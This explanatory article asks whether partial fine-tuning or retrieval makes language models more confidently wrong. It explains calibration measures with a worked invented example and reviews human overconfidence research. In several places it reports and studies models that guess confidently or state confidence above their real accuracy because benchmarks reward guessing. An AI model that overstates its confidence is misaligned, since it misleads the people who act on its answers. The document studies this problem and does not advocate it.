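# Does partial domain training make AI systems more confidently wrong than no training?

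## Deciding what counts as "more confidently wrong"

A language model is a computer program that has learned to predict what comes next in a passage by training on a very large body of text. Training sets its parameters, the billions of stored numbers that turn an input into an output. At this stage it is called a base model. Given the opening lines of a court judgment, it will continue the judgment, but it won't reliably answer a question. Developers usually train it further on sample requests and replies, and on ratings of its own replies, until it follows instructions and holds a conversation. It is then called an instruction-tuned model, the kind that ChatGPT and Claude run on.

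Such a model has learned something about almost every subject but not enough about most specialist ones. An organisation that wants one for tax law, or for servicing a particular make of turbine, commonly adds material through fine-tuning or retrieval. Fine-tuning continues training an existing model on chosen examples, which changes its parameters. Retrieval leaves the parameters unchanged and uses a search program to fetch documents that look relevant, which the model receives along with the question. The material is often incomplete, as when a firm has only a few thousand answered questions or a document store with gaps. Partial domain training means fine-tuning or retrieval that covers only part of what the field requires.

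The worry is that partial training leaves a model worse, in one respect, than no training. Asked about an unfamiliar turbine fault, the untrained model might have answered "I don't know". The partially trained one has learned the vocabulary, so it confidently gives a torque setting that is wrong. OpenAI's 2025 plain-language essay *Why language models hallucinate* offers some support for this worry. A model with no Māori can decline a question in Māori, while a model with a little Māori has to determine how confident to be in each answer. This argument explains why the task gets harder, but the opposite outcome is about as easy to imagine, because training also adds right answers and more exposure to a field could help a model judge the limits of its knowledge.

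To answer the question, we need a definition of "more confidently wrong" that someone could check on a real system, so confidence has to be a number. A model's confidence in an answer is the probability that the answer is right, either as the model states it ("90% sure") or as its output probabilities imply, and the two can differ. Calibration is the agreement between confidence and the share of answers that are right. When a well-calibrated model gives answers at 90% confidence, nine in ten of them are right. Abstention means declining to answer, such as by saying "I don't know". Developers publish little about any of this. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) reviewed the public reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration figures in any of them.

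### Which system, how much material, compared with what

The claim that "a little training makes a model more confidently wrong" omits most of the details needed to test it. It does not specify the model, whether the domain material was supplied by fine-tuning or retrieval, the dose (how much material the model has had, in examples or training steps), or which part of the field the material covered. Two hundred examples about value-added tax and twenty thousand across all of tax law are both "some tax training", but there is no reason to expect the same result from them.

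To isolate the effect of domain training, the specialist model has to be compared with its parent, the exact model it was made from. For a chat assistant, the parent is usually an instruction-tuned model. Using the base model underneath instead would mix the effect of domain training with that of general post-training, which *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) found multiplies confident errors by itself. Parent and specialist need the same questions, the same instructions and the same method of measuring confidence. The choice of questions can also decide the result. A test made only from material the specialist has already seen will make it look better than it is. The place to look for problems is in untaught questions, which are questions from the trained field whose answers were not in the training material.

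Another useful comparison is a system that says "I don't know" to everything. It makes no mistakes and provides no answers, as *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out, so nobody would deploy it. But it is harder to beat than it looks once wrong answers are penalized.

A confident error is a wrong answer at or above a chosen confidence level, say 90%. Partial domain training has made a system more confidently wrong on a given set of questions if the trained version makes more confident errors per 100 questions asked than its parent. Whether the trained version is worse overall also depends on how much its extra right answers are worth.

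*Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) used this kind of count for legal questions. It measured the share of all cases in which a chatbot was wrong while rating its own confidence at 9 out of 10 or higher. The share was 31.7% for Meta AI, 15.0% for Perplexity AI and 6.7% for ChatGPT. ChatGPT was also the most confident of the three, averaging 9.4 out of 10 on the modern statutory cases, so high confidence alone does not produce a high count. Presumably ChatGPT was right more often, and more of its confidence was justified.

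### Three ways for the count to rise

For any system at all,

confident errors per 100 questions = 100 × (share of questions answered) × (share of answers at or above the confidence level) × (share of those answers that are wrong).

This accounting separates three changes that the word "overconfident" can refer to. The system can abstain less, so that it answers more questions. Its confidence can rise, so that more of its answers reach the confidence threshold. Or its accuracy can fall among the answers that reach the threshold.

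A hypothetical system is asked 100 questions and answers 40. It gives 20 answers at 90% confidence, of which 18 are right, and 20 at 60% confidence, of which 12 are right. It is perfectly calibrated and makes two errors at 90% confidence (100 × 0.40 × 0.50 × 0.10 = 2). The next examples change one thing about this system at a time.

- If accuracy falls, so that only 14 of the 20 answers at 90% are right, the count goes from two to six.
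- If confidence rises, so that the system gives exactly the same 40 answers but attaches 90% to all of them, the count goes to ten, although no answer has changed.
- If abstention falls, so that the system answers 80 questions in the same proportions as before, the count goes to four.

In the last case, the system's answers at 90% confidence are still right nine times in ten, so calling it overconfident would be unfair, but its users now see twice as many confident errors. It seems better to count such cases, and to report which of the three factors changed, because the extra errors matter as much as any others to someone who has to act on the answers. Leaving these cases out would also be defensible.

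A model does not necessarily get better at abstaining as it becomes more accurate. *AbstentionBench* (2025) tested models on questions they should decline to answer. The more accurate models abstained better on mathematics problems with missing information, but worse on questions about events after their training data ended.

Suppose the invented system now receives some domain training and answers 90 of the same 100 questions. It gives 70 answers at 90% confidence, of which 46 are right, and 20 at 60% confidence, of which 8 are right.

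| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right / wrong / abstained | 30 / 10 / 60 | 54 / 36 / 10 |
| Average confidence of answers | 75% | 83.3% |
| Share of answers that are right | 75% | 60% |
| Overconfidence gap | 0 points | 23.3 points |
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0.233 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.165 | 0.283 |
| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| Errors at 90% confidence, per 100 asked | 2 | 24 |

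The share of questions answered rose from 0.40 to 0.90, the share of answers given at 90% confidence from 0.50 to 0.78, and the share of those confident answers that are wrong from 0.10 to 0.34. These factors grew 2.25, 1.56 and 3.43 times, so the share of all questions answered wrongly at 90% confidence grew twelvefold. The trained system also gives 24 more right answers than its parent, so someone who looked only at right answers would call the training a clear success.

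### What each measure misses

The overconfidence gap is the simplest of the figures in the table:

gap = average confidence − share of given answers that are right.

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, borrowed this measure from psychology and applied it to 11 language models. Averaged over all their question sets, the models reported 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time, a gap of nine points. The measure's main strength is that subtracting accuracy from confidence distinguishes overconfidence from underconfidence. Its weakness is that overconfidence on some answers can cancel underconfidence on others. Suppose a system gave 50 answers at 90% confidence and 50 at 50%, and got 35 right in each group. Average confidence and accuracy would both be 70%, so the gap would be zero even though 15 of the answers given at 90% confidence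 were wrong.

Difficulty also affects the gap. Michael and colleagues asked models to guess a person's age at death to within a set number of years, and took the true odds from US life tables. On the hardest version, the models averaged 34.2% confidence when the real probability was 9.6%, while on easier versions they tended to be underconfident. In the invented example, the trained system answers 50 more questions than its parent did, and those are probably the harder ones, so part of its 23-point gap may come from the added questions rather than from any change in how it assigns confidence.

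Expected calibration error, or ECE, avoids the cancelling. It sorts answers into groups ("bins") by confidence and averages the distance between confidence and accuracy in each:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N the number of answers altogether. For the trained system this gives (70/90) × |0.657 − 0.9| + (20/90) × |0.4 − 0.6|, or 0.233. That equals the gap only because both groups miss in the same direction. The vertical bars throw the direction away: a system that was too modest by the same amounts would have an identical ECE. *V-ECE* (2026) repairs this by splitting calibration error into an overconfident part and an underconfident part that add up to the whole.

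The choice of bins is arbitrary. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, used ten of equal width, whereas Michael and colleagues added an eleventh for answers at exactly 100%. A more troubling problem is that a system can have an ECE of zero even if its confidence scores don't separate right answers from wrong ones. If the trained system got 60% of its answers right and attached 60% confidence to every one, its ECE would be zero, but the scores wouldn't help anyone pick out the answers to check. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) gives a real example, comparing a model's stated confidence with its internal confidence on the same predictions about clean images. The two looked alike on a calibration plot, but internal confidence separated right from wrong far better, with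 an AUROC of 0.92 against 0.49 for stated confidence.

AUROC measures that separation. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The parent in the example has 30 right answers and 10 wrong, which makes 300 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 144 pairs and the two tie in 132, so AUROC is (144 + 66) / 300 = 0.70. After training it is 0.59, not far above the 0.5 expected from chance. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence levels, not on how high they are. If the trained system's two confidence levels had been 99% and 98% instead of 90% and 60%, its AUROC would be the same.

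The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (p_i − y_i)²

where p_i is the confidence in answer i, and y_i is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If an answer's true chance of being right is q and the system states p, the expected score works out as (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The first term is zero only when the system states the true chance, so honesty is the best policy. The second term is there however honest the system is, and it is why the parent scores 0.165 with perfect calibration. A change in the Brier score can therefore mean worse self-assessment or just a different mix of easy and uncertain answers, and the single number won't tell them apart.

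All four measures are computed only from the answers a system gives. In the variant above where the parent answers 80 questions instead of 40 in the same proportions, confident errors double, but the gap, the ECE, the AUROC and the Brier score don't change. Conversely, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) observe in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that a model which is always wrong and always reports 0% confidence has no calibration error.

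Counting confident errors per 100 questions asked does detect a fall in abstention, but it has defects. The confidence threshold is arbitrary, and a count that starts at 90% misses a wrong answer given at 89%. The count gives no credit for right answers, so a system that never answers gets a perfect score of zero. It also depends heavily on the answer key, because a confident right answer that is marked wrong counts as a confident error. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) found a scoring program that treated "Hazell" and "James Hazell" as different answers. Correcting such cases raised one model's accuracy by four points and another's by three.

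The distortion can be large. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) audited question-answering systems from six labs and found that 72% of wrong answers came with a stated confidence of 80 or more out of 100. A provisional re-marking lowered that share to about 50%. Confident errors appeared under every scoring method, but their share of wrong answers varied.

The name "hallucination rate" can mislead. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test of specialist knowledge, defines it as wrong answers divided by all responses that are not fully right, including abstentions. In the invented example, it rises from 10/70, or 14%, to 36/46, or 78%. But it can also rise while errors fall. If a system goes from 50 right, 20 wrong and 30 abstentions to 80 right, 10 wrong and 10 abstentions, its errors halve but its hallucination rate rises from 40% to 50%.

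### What a wrong answer costs

These measures alone can't determine whether 24 more right answers are worth 22 more confident errors, because that also depends on how harmful a wrong answer is. If a right answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −k, where k is the harm of a wrong answer measured in right answers, the parent scores 30 − 10k and the trained system 54 − 36k. Training added a net 50 answers, 24 right and 26 wrong, so the trained system scores higher only when 24 exceeds 26k, that is, when k is below about 0.92.

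The system that never answers scores 0 whatever k is, and it overtakes the trained system at k = 1.5 and the parent at k = 3. If wrong answers do little enough harm that k is below 0.92, as in a brainstorming aid, the training was worth it. If k is between 0.92 and 3, the untrained parent is the better system. Above 3, as might be the case for drug doses, both do more harm than good as they stand.

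The same scoring shows when a system ought to answer at all. If an answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score is p − k(1 − p), and abstaining scores 0. Answering is better when

p > k / (1 + k).

With k = 1 the threshold is 50%, with k = 3 it is 75%, and with k = 9 it is 90%. A threshold t corresponds to a penalty of t / (1 − t). *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to Chow's 1970 work on when a classifier should refuse to classify. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), which introduced the SimpleQA test of short factual questions, proposed this kind of scoring for chatbots and noted that none of the models it evaluated would have scored above zero at k = 9.

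How well the rule works depends on how accurate the system's confidence is. Set k at 3, so that a system should answer only above 75%. The parent drops its answers at 60% confidence and keeps the other 20, which raises its score from 0 to 12. The trained system applies the same rule and keeps 70 answers with a claimed confidence of 90%. But only 46 of those are right, so it scores 46 − (3 × 24) = −26, which is worse than if it had answered nothing.

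At k = 1 the error is in the opposite direction. The trained system scores 18 and the parent scores 20. If its owner had known that the answers given at 60% confidence were right only 40% of the time, and had suppressed them, the trained system would have scored 22 and beaten the parent. At this value of k, the training did add something useful, but unreliable confidence figures kept the owner from benefiting from it.

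The trained system attempted far more questions than its parent, which could make the comparison unfair to it. Researchers on abstention therefore separate coverage, the share of questions answered, from risk, the share of those answers that are wrong. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) compares methods at matched coverage, adjusting the confidence threshold of one until it answers as many questions as the other. In the example, the trained system would have to keep only 40 of its 70 answers. It gives all 70 the same 90% confidence, so it can only choose among them at random. Its expected risk is then 34%, against 25% for the parent, so answering more questions explains some of the damage but not all of it.

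### Tests that reward guessing

If k is zero, the threshold k/(1 + k) is also zero, so a model should always answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that most tests of language models work this way. On an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, a student who is unsure should guess. Likewise, a model that always guesses will score higher than one that has the same knowledge but admits uncertainty. Of the ten influential benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit that could still be less than the credit for a fair answer with factual errors. Guessing persists because developers use such scores to choose data, methods and finished models.

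In an example from their 2026 paper, GPT-5-mini got 16.0% of SimpleQA questions right and 20.8% wrong, and abstained on the rest. The older o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. o4-mini was more accurate, but a penalty of only 0.09 points per wrong answer would put GPT-5-mini ahead. When the instructions stated that abstaining earned nothing, GPT-5-mini stopped abstaining and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, above o4-mini's 20.2%.

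Kalai and colleagues propose printing the scoring rule in the question, so that a model can adjust its abstention to the stakes. For a 75% threshold, the instructions would set a penalty of three points per mistake. (The 2025 paper prints two, but its own formula gives three, as does the later version.) They tested the idea on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, along with a simple safeguard in which the model generates two answers and abstains if they disagree. Under ordinary accuracy scoring, the safeguard lowered all four models' scores, with Gemini 3 Pro falling from 0.71 to 0.61. With a penalty of one point per error, it raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 0.43 to 0.52. With stated penalties of three or nine points, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so a system that never answers would have scored higher.

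The argument's arithmetic is hard to fault, but it is less clear how much of any particular model's guessing comes from this kind of selection, because the argument shows what accuracy scoring favours and not what else happened in training. Kalai and colleagues concede that stated penalties are somewhat artificial, since real users seldom specify a threshold. Still, the argument applies directly to specialist models. A team that fine-tunes a model on two thousand tax questions and keeps whichever trial version gets the most held-out questions right has set k to zero, perhaps without noticing. In the invented example, that team would see the trained system score 54 against 30 and release it. The rise in confident errors would then come partly from how the team chose and partly from the training itself.

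Scoring has begun to change. AA-Omniscience sets k at 1 and covers 42 topics in fields such as law, health and engineering. When it appeared in 2025, only three of the 36 models tested scored above zero, and Jackson and colleagues acknowledged that a model that answered nothing would have come fourth. On the current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Gemini 4 Carbon leads with a net score of 54. Claude Fable 5.1 is the most accurate model, with 68% of the questions right, but its net score is 46, so which of the two ranks first still depends on k. The test also counts towards the firm's widely followed overall ranking. According to Raschka's *AA Intelligence Index*, accuracy on the test has a weight of 10% in that ranking and avoiding hallucination has a weight of 5%.

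## What studies of people lead one to expect

Psychologists have hypothesised that people are most overconfident when they have intermediate knowledge of a subject, which resembles the worry about partial training. On this view, people who know nothing about a subject usually realise it, those who have learned a little overestimate how far their knowledge extends, and those who have learned a lot have been surprised often enough to be careful again.

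This differs from the better-known Dunning-Kruger effect, which Justin Kruger and David Dunning described in 1999. They claimed that the least skilled people overrate themselves most, because people need the same skill to do a task well as to notice when they have done it badly.

The two hypotheses predict different effects from initial training. If Kruger and Dunning are right, untrained people have the widest gap between confidence and accuracy, and training that makes them more accurate should narrow it. If overconfidence peaks partway through training, initial training should widen the gap and only later training should narrow it. So the Dunning-Kruger effect, which people often cite as a warning about a little knowledge, would be mildly reassuring about partial training. *The psychology of being a beginner* (2022) distinguishes "rank beginners", who have learned nothing, from "experienced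 beginners", who have learned a little. A study that groups both as unskilled can't show which of them are overconfident.

### Beginners who get a few right

*Overconfidence among beginners* (Sanchez and Dunning, 2018) tracked people's confidence from their first attempt at an unfamiliar task. In four of its six studies, participants had to learn from clues that pointed to the right answer only some of the time. In one version, they played doctors after a zombie apocalypse, diagnosing invented diseases from symptoms and learning after each case whether they were right. Dunning explained in an article excerpted in HotAir's *Skeptics say do your own research. It's not that simple* (2022) that the symptoms gave limited information, so a sensible doctor would have stayed somewhat unsure.

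Duke's *Bad News in the Event of a Zombie Apocalypse* takes its figures from a Harvard Business Review piece by Sanchez and Dunning. At the start, participants were right 55% of the time but estimated their accuracy at 50%. After a few more correct diagnoses, they estimated it at 73%, though it was still below 60%. They had gone from underestimating their accuracy by five points to overestimating it by more than 13.

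Sanchez and Dunning traced the surge in confidence to theories that participants formed from a handful of cases and trusted more than those cases justified. After later cases contradicted the theories, confidence levelled off while accuracy kept improving slowly, which brought the two closer together. Confidence never fell, and after the pause it began to rise again. The "peak" is therefore a peak in the gap between confidence and accuracy, which narrowed because participants became more accurate rather than less confident.

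This experiment had only forty participants, according to VICE's *You Can Train Your Brain to Be Just Confident Enough*. The two remaining studies looked for the same pattern in financial literacy at different ages. Self-ratings jump among young adults, flatten among older ones and rise again in late adulthood, whereas actual knowledge rises slowly throughout. This is suggestive, but people of different ages differ in many ways besides how much they have learned about money.

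### Confidence about things nobody taught

In the zombie task, people learned a task and then rated themselves on that same task. A fine-tuned model, however, has often learned part of a field and faces questions about the rest. Atir and Dunning (2025) studied a case closer to this in *Learning More Than You Can Know*. They asked students who had taken an introductory finance class how familiar they were with finance terms, some of which did not exist. These students claimed more familiarity with the bogus terms than students from a control class did. They were also more confident that they could answer questions about the bogus terms, even with incentives at stake. A class in psychology and law had the same effect, and its students were still claiming too much two years later.

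Students choose their classes, so the finance students might have differed from the others before they took the class. To address this, Atir and Dunning ran two further experiments in which they randomly assigned participants to introductory training on GPS or on an unrelated topic. The GPS group claimed more knowledge of made-up GPS terms. They were also more confident about real GPS material that the training hadn't covered, even after Atir and Dunning adjusted for test scores.

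This is probably the human result most relevant to specialist models, because it concerns untaught questions and random assignment rules out most other explanations. Atir and Dunning suggest that people became more overconfident because the training made them think of themselves as more expert and gave them a rough framework into which unfamiliar material seemed to fit. Someone who has just learned that a GPS receiver times signals from satellites could come up with a plausible meaning for "orbital phase lock" (a term made up for this example), while someone without the lesson would just be puzzled. But the experiments compare introductory training with none, so they can't show whether further training would reverse the rise in overconfidence.

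Von Hoyer, Bientzle and colleagues (2022), in *False certainty in the acquisition of anatomical and physiotherapeutic knowledge*, found something similar in real courses. They tested 255 medical and physiotherapy students before and after a single course unit on either shoulder anatomy or gait analysis. The students judged statements true or false and rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 6. Confidence in wrong answers rose in all five groups. Among the medical students, it rose from 2.73 to 3.33. One physiotherapy group showed no measurable learning, getting 54% of answers right both before and after, yet its confidence in wrong answers rose from 3.70 to 4.12. Only two groups became significantly better at giving right answers higher confidence ratings than wrong ones.

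Two things weaken this evidence. No group took the test twice without the course in between, so some of the rise could come from having seen the questions before. Higher confidence in wrong answers also does not necessarily mean a larger number of confident errors, because four of the groups gave fewer wrong answers after the course.

### Wrong answers in place of "don't know"

The best-known evidence for a peak at intermediate knowledge comes from surveys. LIP's *With little knowledge comes great confidence* (2023), a press release from a Portuguese research institute, describes a study by Simone Lackner and colleagues of four large surveys of scientific knowledge, which covered 30 years in Europe and the United States. Respondents could mark each statement "true", "false" or "don't know". Lackner and colleagues never asked them how confident they were. They took the ratio

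wrong answers / "don't know" answers

as a measure of overconfidence, on the reasoning that someone who answers wrongly believed they knew. *Intermediate science knowledge predicts overconfidence* (2024), a journal commentary, calls the measure novel. It is in fact a close relative of the "hallucination rate" that AA-Omniscience uses for language models. If the ratio is r, the share of wrong answers among all responses that are not right is r / (1 + r). For the invented system in the earlier example, r goes from 10/60, or 0.17, before training to 36/10, or 3.6, after it.

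Overconfidence on this measure grew faster than knowledge and was highest among people with intermediate knowledge. Joana Gonçalves-Sá, who led the study, says in Nautilus' *A Little Bit of Science Knowledge Is a Dangerous Thing* (2023) that it used about 90,000 questionnaires. People who knew very little and people who knew a great deal said "don't know" more often than those in between. Gonçalves-Sá says this contradicts the Dunning-Kruger effect, under which the least knowledgeable people would be the most overconfident.

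However, because the questions are true-or-false, guessing would make overconfidence appear to rise from the bottom of the knowledge scale to the middle even if knowledge had no effect on confidence. If two people know none of the answers to 20 such questions, one might say "don't know" every time and score zero, while the other guesses every time and gets about ten right. The guesser ends up in the middle of the scale with about ten wrong answers and no "don't knows", and so looks like an overconfident person of intermediate knowledge. Guessing would not explain why overconfidence falls again towards the top.

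Lackner and colleagues also ran a new survey and checked their conclusion with two direct measures of confidence, which again rose faster than knowledge. This supports their conclusion, although it is a weaker finding than a peak. They caution that their measure might not carry over to other subjects, or to surveys that penalise wrong answers heavily, and that the study does not establish causation. Penalties matter for models too, because a low rate of "don't know" may be due as much to scoring that rewards guessing as to self-assessment, as with the AI benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues criticised.

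### Five minutes with a symptom sheet

A convincing test for a peak would assign people at random to no knowledge, a little or a lot. Hong, Son and Kim (2026), in *Metacognition and diagnostic decision-making*, tried to do this with 86 undergraduates in the United States. Thirty got no help, 27 studied a sheet of diseases and their symptoms for five minutes and then worked without it, and 29 had the sheet beside them throughout.

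Everyone then diagnosed six hypothetical patients. The students saw each patient's symptoms, such as a fever above 38 °C, in three sets. After each set, they chose among four illnesses and rated their confidence from 25% (the chance of guessing correctly) to 100%. Three physicians had reviewed the cases, and Hong and colleagues kept only those that people in a pilot study diagnosed correctly 40% to 60% of the time. In a second experiment, the same students, in the same groups, diagnosed six new patients, but could stop after any set of symptoms or ask for more.

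| | No sheet | Sheet studied for five minutes | Sheet kept throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: gap at stages 1, 2, 3 (points) | 12, 14, 23 | 26, 36, 37 | 6, 8, 3 |
| Experiment 2: gap at stages 1, 2, 3 (points) | 16, 22, 18 | 28, 32, 33 | 12, 13, 12 |
| Experiment 2: asked for more after stage 1 | 60% | 42% | 60% |
| Experiment 2: asked for more after stage 2 | 45% | 33% | 61% |

The students who had studied briefly were the most overconfident at every stage of both experiments, and were also the least interested in finding out more. Averaged over the two decisions, they asked for further symptoms 15 percentage points less often than students with no sheet and 22 points less often than students who kept it. These rates cover 74 of the 86 students. Hong and colleagues think the real danger of partial knowledge is that people stop looking before they reach the symptom that would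 have changed their minds.

In Experiment 1, the brief-study group's wider gap seems to reflect both higher confidence and lower accuracy. The group was nine points less accurate than either of the others, and its gap was 16 points wider than the no-sheet group's, so roughly nine of those points came from worse diagnoses and seven from higher confidence. The lower accuracy is odd, since the group had spent five minutes with correct information, and it may be due to chance because the group had fewer than 30 people. In Experiment 2, accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, yet the brief-study group's gap was 12 points wider than the no-sheet group's. That difference presumably comes mostly from confidence, so Experiment 2 is better evidence that brief study inflates confidence.

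The second experiment isn't an independent replication, though, because the same people did both experiments in one session and stayed in the same groups. If chance had put more naturally confident students in the brief-study group, they would have widened its gap both times. As a check, Hong and colleagues asked everyone at the end to rate their own medical knowledge, and the groups' ratings came close to differing significantly (p = 0.08). The study's registration doesn't help much either, because they wrote it after collecting and analysing the data.

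A bigger difficulty is that Hong and colleagues describe their third group in two ways. They call it "Long-knowledge" and treat it as the well-informed end of the curve. In the design section, they describe its material as a more extensive worksheet that includes features distinguishing the illnesses. In the procedure section, the group simply keeps the sheet that the others had studied for five minutes. If the second description is accurate, the experiment compares people who half-remember a reference with people who can consult it. It would then show that overconfidence rises after a little study, but not whether more study reduces it. The third group's low gap would instead be evidence for keeping reference material to hand, which is closer to retrieval than to further fine-tuning.

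The staged cases follow a 1965 experiment in which Oskamp gave 32 participants successive instalments of information about a single patient. According to Hong and colleagues, the clinicians' confidence rose substantially with each instalment but their accuracy rose only modestly, so overconfidence grew. Hong and colleagues saw a similar rise from stage to stage in some groups, but it was not statistically significant. Oskamp varied how much people knew about the case, whereas Hong and colleagues also varied how much they knew about diseases in general. A retrieval system can fail in either way, since a document may add details about the question without supplying what is needed to answer it.

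### How much of the Dunning-Kruger effect is arithmetic

Much of the dispute over the Dunning-Kruger effect concerns how researchers plot it. As *Less-Intelligent and Unaware?* explains, Kruger and Dunning split people into quarters by test score and compared each quarter's average score with its average estimate of its own performance. The bottom quarter's average estimate is well above its average score, while the top quarter's is often below.

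Chance alone can produce a plot like that. Suppose everyone taking a 20-question test has the same skill, enough to get 60% right in the long run, and everyone correctly estimates their skill at 60%. Luck will still spread the scores out. The bottom quarter will average about 46% and appear to overrate itself by 14 points, and the top quarter will average about 74% and appear to underrate itself by the same amount. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. People with extreme scores were partly lucky or unlucky, and that luck doesn't affect their self-estimates.

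Noise in the self-estimates has a similar effect. If people have only a vague idea of how well they did, most will guess near the average, which is too high for weak performers and too low for strong ones. The limits of the scale add to this effect, because someone who scored close to zero has far more room to guess too high than too low. Magnus and Peresetsky (2022), in *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect*, base their explanation on such limits.

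*Skill and self-knowledge* tested how much of the effect needs a psychological explanation. It measured skill in one block of trials and errors of self-estimation in another, so that the same luck could not affect both. Less skilled people still overestimated their own scores more on average, with a correlation of −0.43 between skill and error. But the size of the errors depended overwhelmingly on how well people performed. Differences in their ability to judge themselves contributed next to nothing, or had a weak effect in the opposite direction. This counts against Kruger and Dunning's explanation, that less skilled people are worse at judging themselves, more than it counts against the pattern itself.

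*Unattractive people are unaware of their (un)attractiveness* cites two of Kruger and Dunning's original studies, and later work, as evidence that regression to the mean cannot fully explain the Dunning–Kruger effect. *No strong support for a Dunning–Kruger effect in creativity* gives reason to doubt the effect for creative ability.

These objections matter much less for the idea of a peak in the middle. They apply fully when a researcher sorts people by score and then judges their confidence against the same score. Hong and colleagues instead chose at random who studied the sheet, and the GPS experiments also used random assignment. Sanchez and Dunning followed the same people from one trial to the next. Noisy ratings still make small groups hard to compare, and someone who is purely guessing can't be underconfident on a confidence scale that starts at 25%. But both problems affect all three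 of Hong's groups, so they are unlikely to explain the difference between the groups.

The survey study by Lackner and colleagues is more vulnerable to regression to the mean, because it uses the same answers to measure both a person's knowledge and their overconfidence. But regression would tend to exaggerate overconfidence among the people who know least, and the study found little overconfidence in that group. Guessing is a more serious problem for the study. Researchers who rank language models by test score and plot confidence against it, as some have done with models that write code, face the same objections as Kruger and Dunning.

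### Results that fit badly

Some results look more like a steady decline in overconfidence than a peak. In *Diagnostic accuracy and metacognition in dermatology* (Helm, Baroz and colleagues, 2026), medical students, dermatology residents and qualified dermatologists chose among three diagnoses for photographs of skin conditions. The students were overconfident by 14.8 points, the residents by 5.5 and the dermatologists by 6.3. The students were also barely more confident when they were right than when they were wrong.

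It's hard to say what this means for the hypothesis, because everyone in the study had some medical training. None of the students had taken a formal dermatology tutorial, but several had shadowed dermatologists or seen patients. The result contradicts a peak in the middle if they count as untrained, but they could also count as people with a little knowledge, in which case they are at the peak and Helm and colleagues recorded only the decline after it. Deciding between these readings would require an untrained group. The course-unit study by von Hoyer and colleagues also lacks one, because its students had all begun their professional training before the first test.

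Partly trained people can also be underconfident. *Knowledge, Confidence and Preparedness for Brain Death Determination* tested anaesthesiology residents on how to establish that a patient is brain-dead. They got 80.9% of items right but marked only 64.2% of their answers as confident, a gap of −16.7 points. Even so, 9.2% of their confident answers were wrong, or 5.9 confident errors per 100 items, and about half of the residents made at least one. Because the residents could only mark an answer as confident or not, their gap is hard to compare with one measured on a percentage scale.

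Findings on political knowledge are mixed. *People with the least political knowledge tend to be the most overconfident* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study by psychologist Erika Fulton's team that found overconfidence most common among those who knew least, as Kruger and Dunning would predict. *Study finds little evidence of the Dunning-Kruger effect in political knowledge* (Dolan, 2025) describes a different study, in which people with little political information generally admitted it. That result better matches the zombie task, in which beginners were humble.

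The evidence that a lot of knowledge restores good judgement is also mixed. According to the John Templeton Foundation, Yuhan Han and Dunning found experts in climate science, psychological statistics and investment less overconfident on average than non-experts. *New article in OBHDP (September 11th, 2024)*, a notice from a decision-making journal, describes a paper by Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning which proposes that true expertise makes people less likely to claim knowledge they lack. But von Hoyer and colleagues cite a study in which first-year medical students marked "don't know" on 71% of the questions they did not answer correctly, and final-year students on only 37%. In another study they cite, medical students' confidence rose over ten semesters regardless of what they knew, and they got no better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. If there is a point at which more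 knowledge restores good judgement, years of medical school may not be enough to reach it.

### Predictions for models

If models behave like the people in these studies, overconfidence should rise with a little domain training and fall with more. The evidence for the rise is stronger, because two lines of experiments with random assignment found it. The evidence for the fall comes mainly from surveys, comparisons of experts with other people, and a third group in Hong's experiments that may have had no more material than the second. Someone who compares a parent model with a single specialist version could see a rise, a fall or no change, depending on how much domain training that version had. Detecting both the rise and the fall would require several versions trained on different amounts of material.

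The surveys and the results from medical students also suggest that a partly trained model will say "I don't know" less often than an untrained one. The GPS experiments are a reason to look for this especially on questions the training didn't cover. Hong's second experiment suggests that a model that can choose whether to search for documents should search less after brief training. A test that automatically gives every model the same documents would not detect this.

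One weakness of the analogy is that the participants in the zombie task started with no knowledge of the diseases, which Sanchez and Dunning had invented. A language model has usually read a good deal about its specialist field before anyone fine-tunes it. The model might already be at the intermediate level, in which case more training could improve its self-assessment from the first example. Hong's students are a somewhat better comparison, since they already had everyday knowledge of coughs and fevers.

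A model also has no self-image to protect. People who have taken a finance course have a motive to believe that it taught them something, and any part of the human effect that comes from this motive should not carry over to models. But that motive may not be the main cause. Levy-Garboua, Askari and Gazel (2015), in *Confidence Biases and Learning among Intuitive Bayesians*, found that people learn to be overconfident faster than they learn their true ability, and attribute this to how people update their beliefs from signs of how they are doing, which doesn't require vanity. Nor do hasty theories or frameworks that make unfamiliar terms seem to fit, and a model could plausibly acquire something like both.

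The later fall in overconfidence may carry over to AI models less well than the early rise. Confidence in the zombie task levelled off because participants kept finding out that their diagnoses were wrong. Ordinary fine-tuning trains a model on written answers, but it doesn't normally have the model attempt the question first and then mark the attempt. More of the same training might therefore make a model more accurate without providing the feedback that would lower its confidence.

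## How learning new facts produces confident errors

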